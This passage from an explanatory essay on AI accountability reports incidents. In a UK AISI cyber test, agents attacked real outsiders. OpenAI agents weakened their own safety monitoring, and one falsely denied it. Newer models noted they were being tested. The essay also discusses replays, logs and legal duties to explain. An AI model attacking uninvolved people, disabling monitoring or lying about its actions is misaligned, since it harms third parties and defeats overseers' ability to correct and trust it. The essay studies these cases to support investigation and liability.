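Courts and regulators can use evidence only if someone can collect it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate agents that misbehaved in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that on 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of cyber skills. The agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had switched off some safety filters. Some agents had acted against real people and organisations that were not part of the test.

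Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI counted 19 instances, involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and knew of no real-world harm. Investigators also found faults in the test. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set some tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had not told the agents not to manipulate people, and AISI said it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

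These findings came from records, which show what happened and under what conditions, but not which conditions mattered. In October AISI published a further investigation of Mythos 5, in which researchers put the model back into the scenario and changed some details. They could do this because the model's weights are fixed.

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce its attacks, as it should have if the model had attacked because it thought the target was imaginary. When researchers asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. The model therefore probably did not attack simply because it lacked information about the harm, though perhaps it did not believe what the researchers told it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how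 much safer they would be outside a test.

In a replay, as in the loan example, investigators change one part of the input and see whether the output changes. But an agent may act differently each time, so they need many replays to compare rates. If an agent misbehaved in 30 of 100 replays with a warning and 36 of 100 without it, chance alone could easily explain the gap. Replays can rule out some explanations and support others, but they can't show what happened inside the network, because two different internal processes might produce the same rates.

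In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents had then falsely denied it. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought the cause might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

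Even without one, OpenAI knew what the agents had done and that one agent's account was false. That false denial is a strong reason not to treat an agent's own explanation as a record. The attack on the monitoring is a reason to keep the real record where the agent can't change it. Investigators who have only the agent's word, or a log that the agent can edit, may not find out that there is something to explain.

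OpenAI had already shown in another case how people can act on a failure before they understand it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after seeing new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it turned those failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added monitoring that looks at a whole series of actions. These steps reduce the risk that the same failures will recur, but they give less protection against failures that have a similar cause and look different. An explanation would help most in finding those in advance.

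AISI learned more about causes than OpenAI reported, but neither investigation fully explained why a model acted as it did. A court might not need a full explanation to decide whether a company was careless. It could ask whether the company had set up the test properly, limited the agents' access and noticed the problem quickly. AISI's records are directly relevant to those questions.

### Are duties to explain empty?

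A duty to explain systems that nobody can fully explain might seem to require companies to do the impossible or tell a comforting fiction. Suzuki and Wang advise institutions to assume that explanations will always be somewhat unfaithful, which could be read as support for this view. On this view, companies would produce plausible letters, officials would file them, and nobody would know any more about the decisions.

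The CJEU asked Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to one person. It did not ask for a full explanation, and specifically said that a detailed description of every step would not be good enough, so the first half of the objection misdescribes the law. A lender can supply much of what the court required by rerunning its model, even if nobody can interpret the weights.

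The worry about comforting fictions is more serious because one has already been given. CK received an explanation that did not match the decision about her. She had reason to suspect it because it showed a good score, yet the phone company had refused her. If the firm had sent an equally false explanation that fit the refusal, such as a low income, she would probably have had no reason to question it. To expose the false explanation, an authority or an expert would need the saved model and her data to check whether a higher income changed the result.

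Testing, records and liability do not depend on a full explanation, so they would still be useful if one were impossible. The FDA can reject an update that fails its tests. A log can show which version of a model made a decision, and a court can order compensation for an injury without knowing what any weight means. But tests can miss rare cases, as they did with KataGo, logs can be deleted after six months, and compensation comes only after someone has been hurt.

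They also can't entirely replace reasons. A credit model might pass every accuracy test and still reject a woman's application because her postcode acts as a proxy for her ethnic origin. The Product Liability Directive would give her nothing, since she has no injury or damaged property. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Even a partial explanation would help her, provided someone independent could check it against the model that rejected her.
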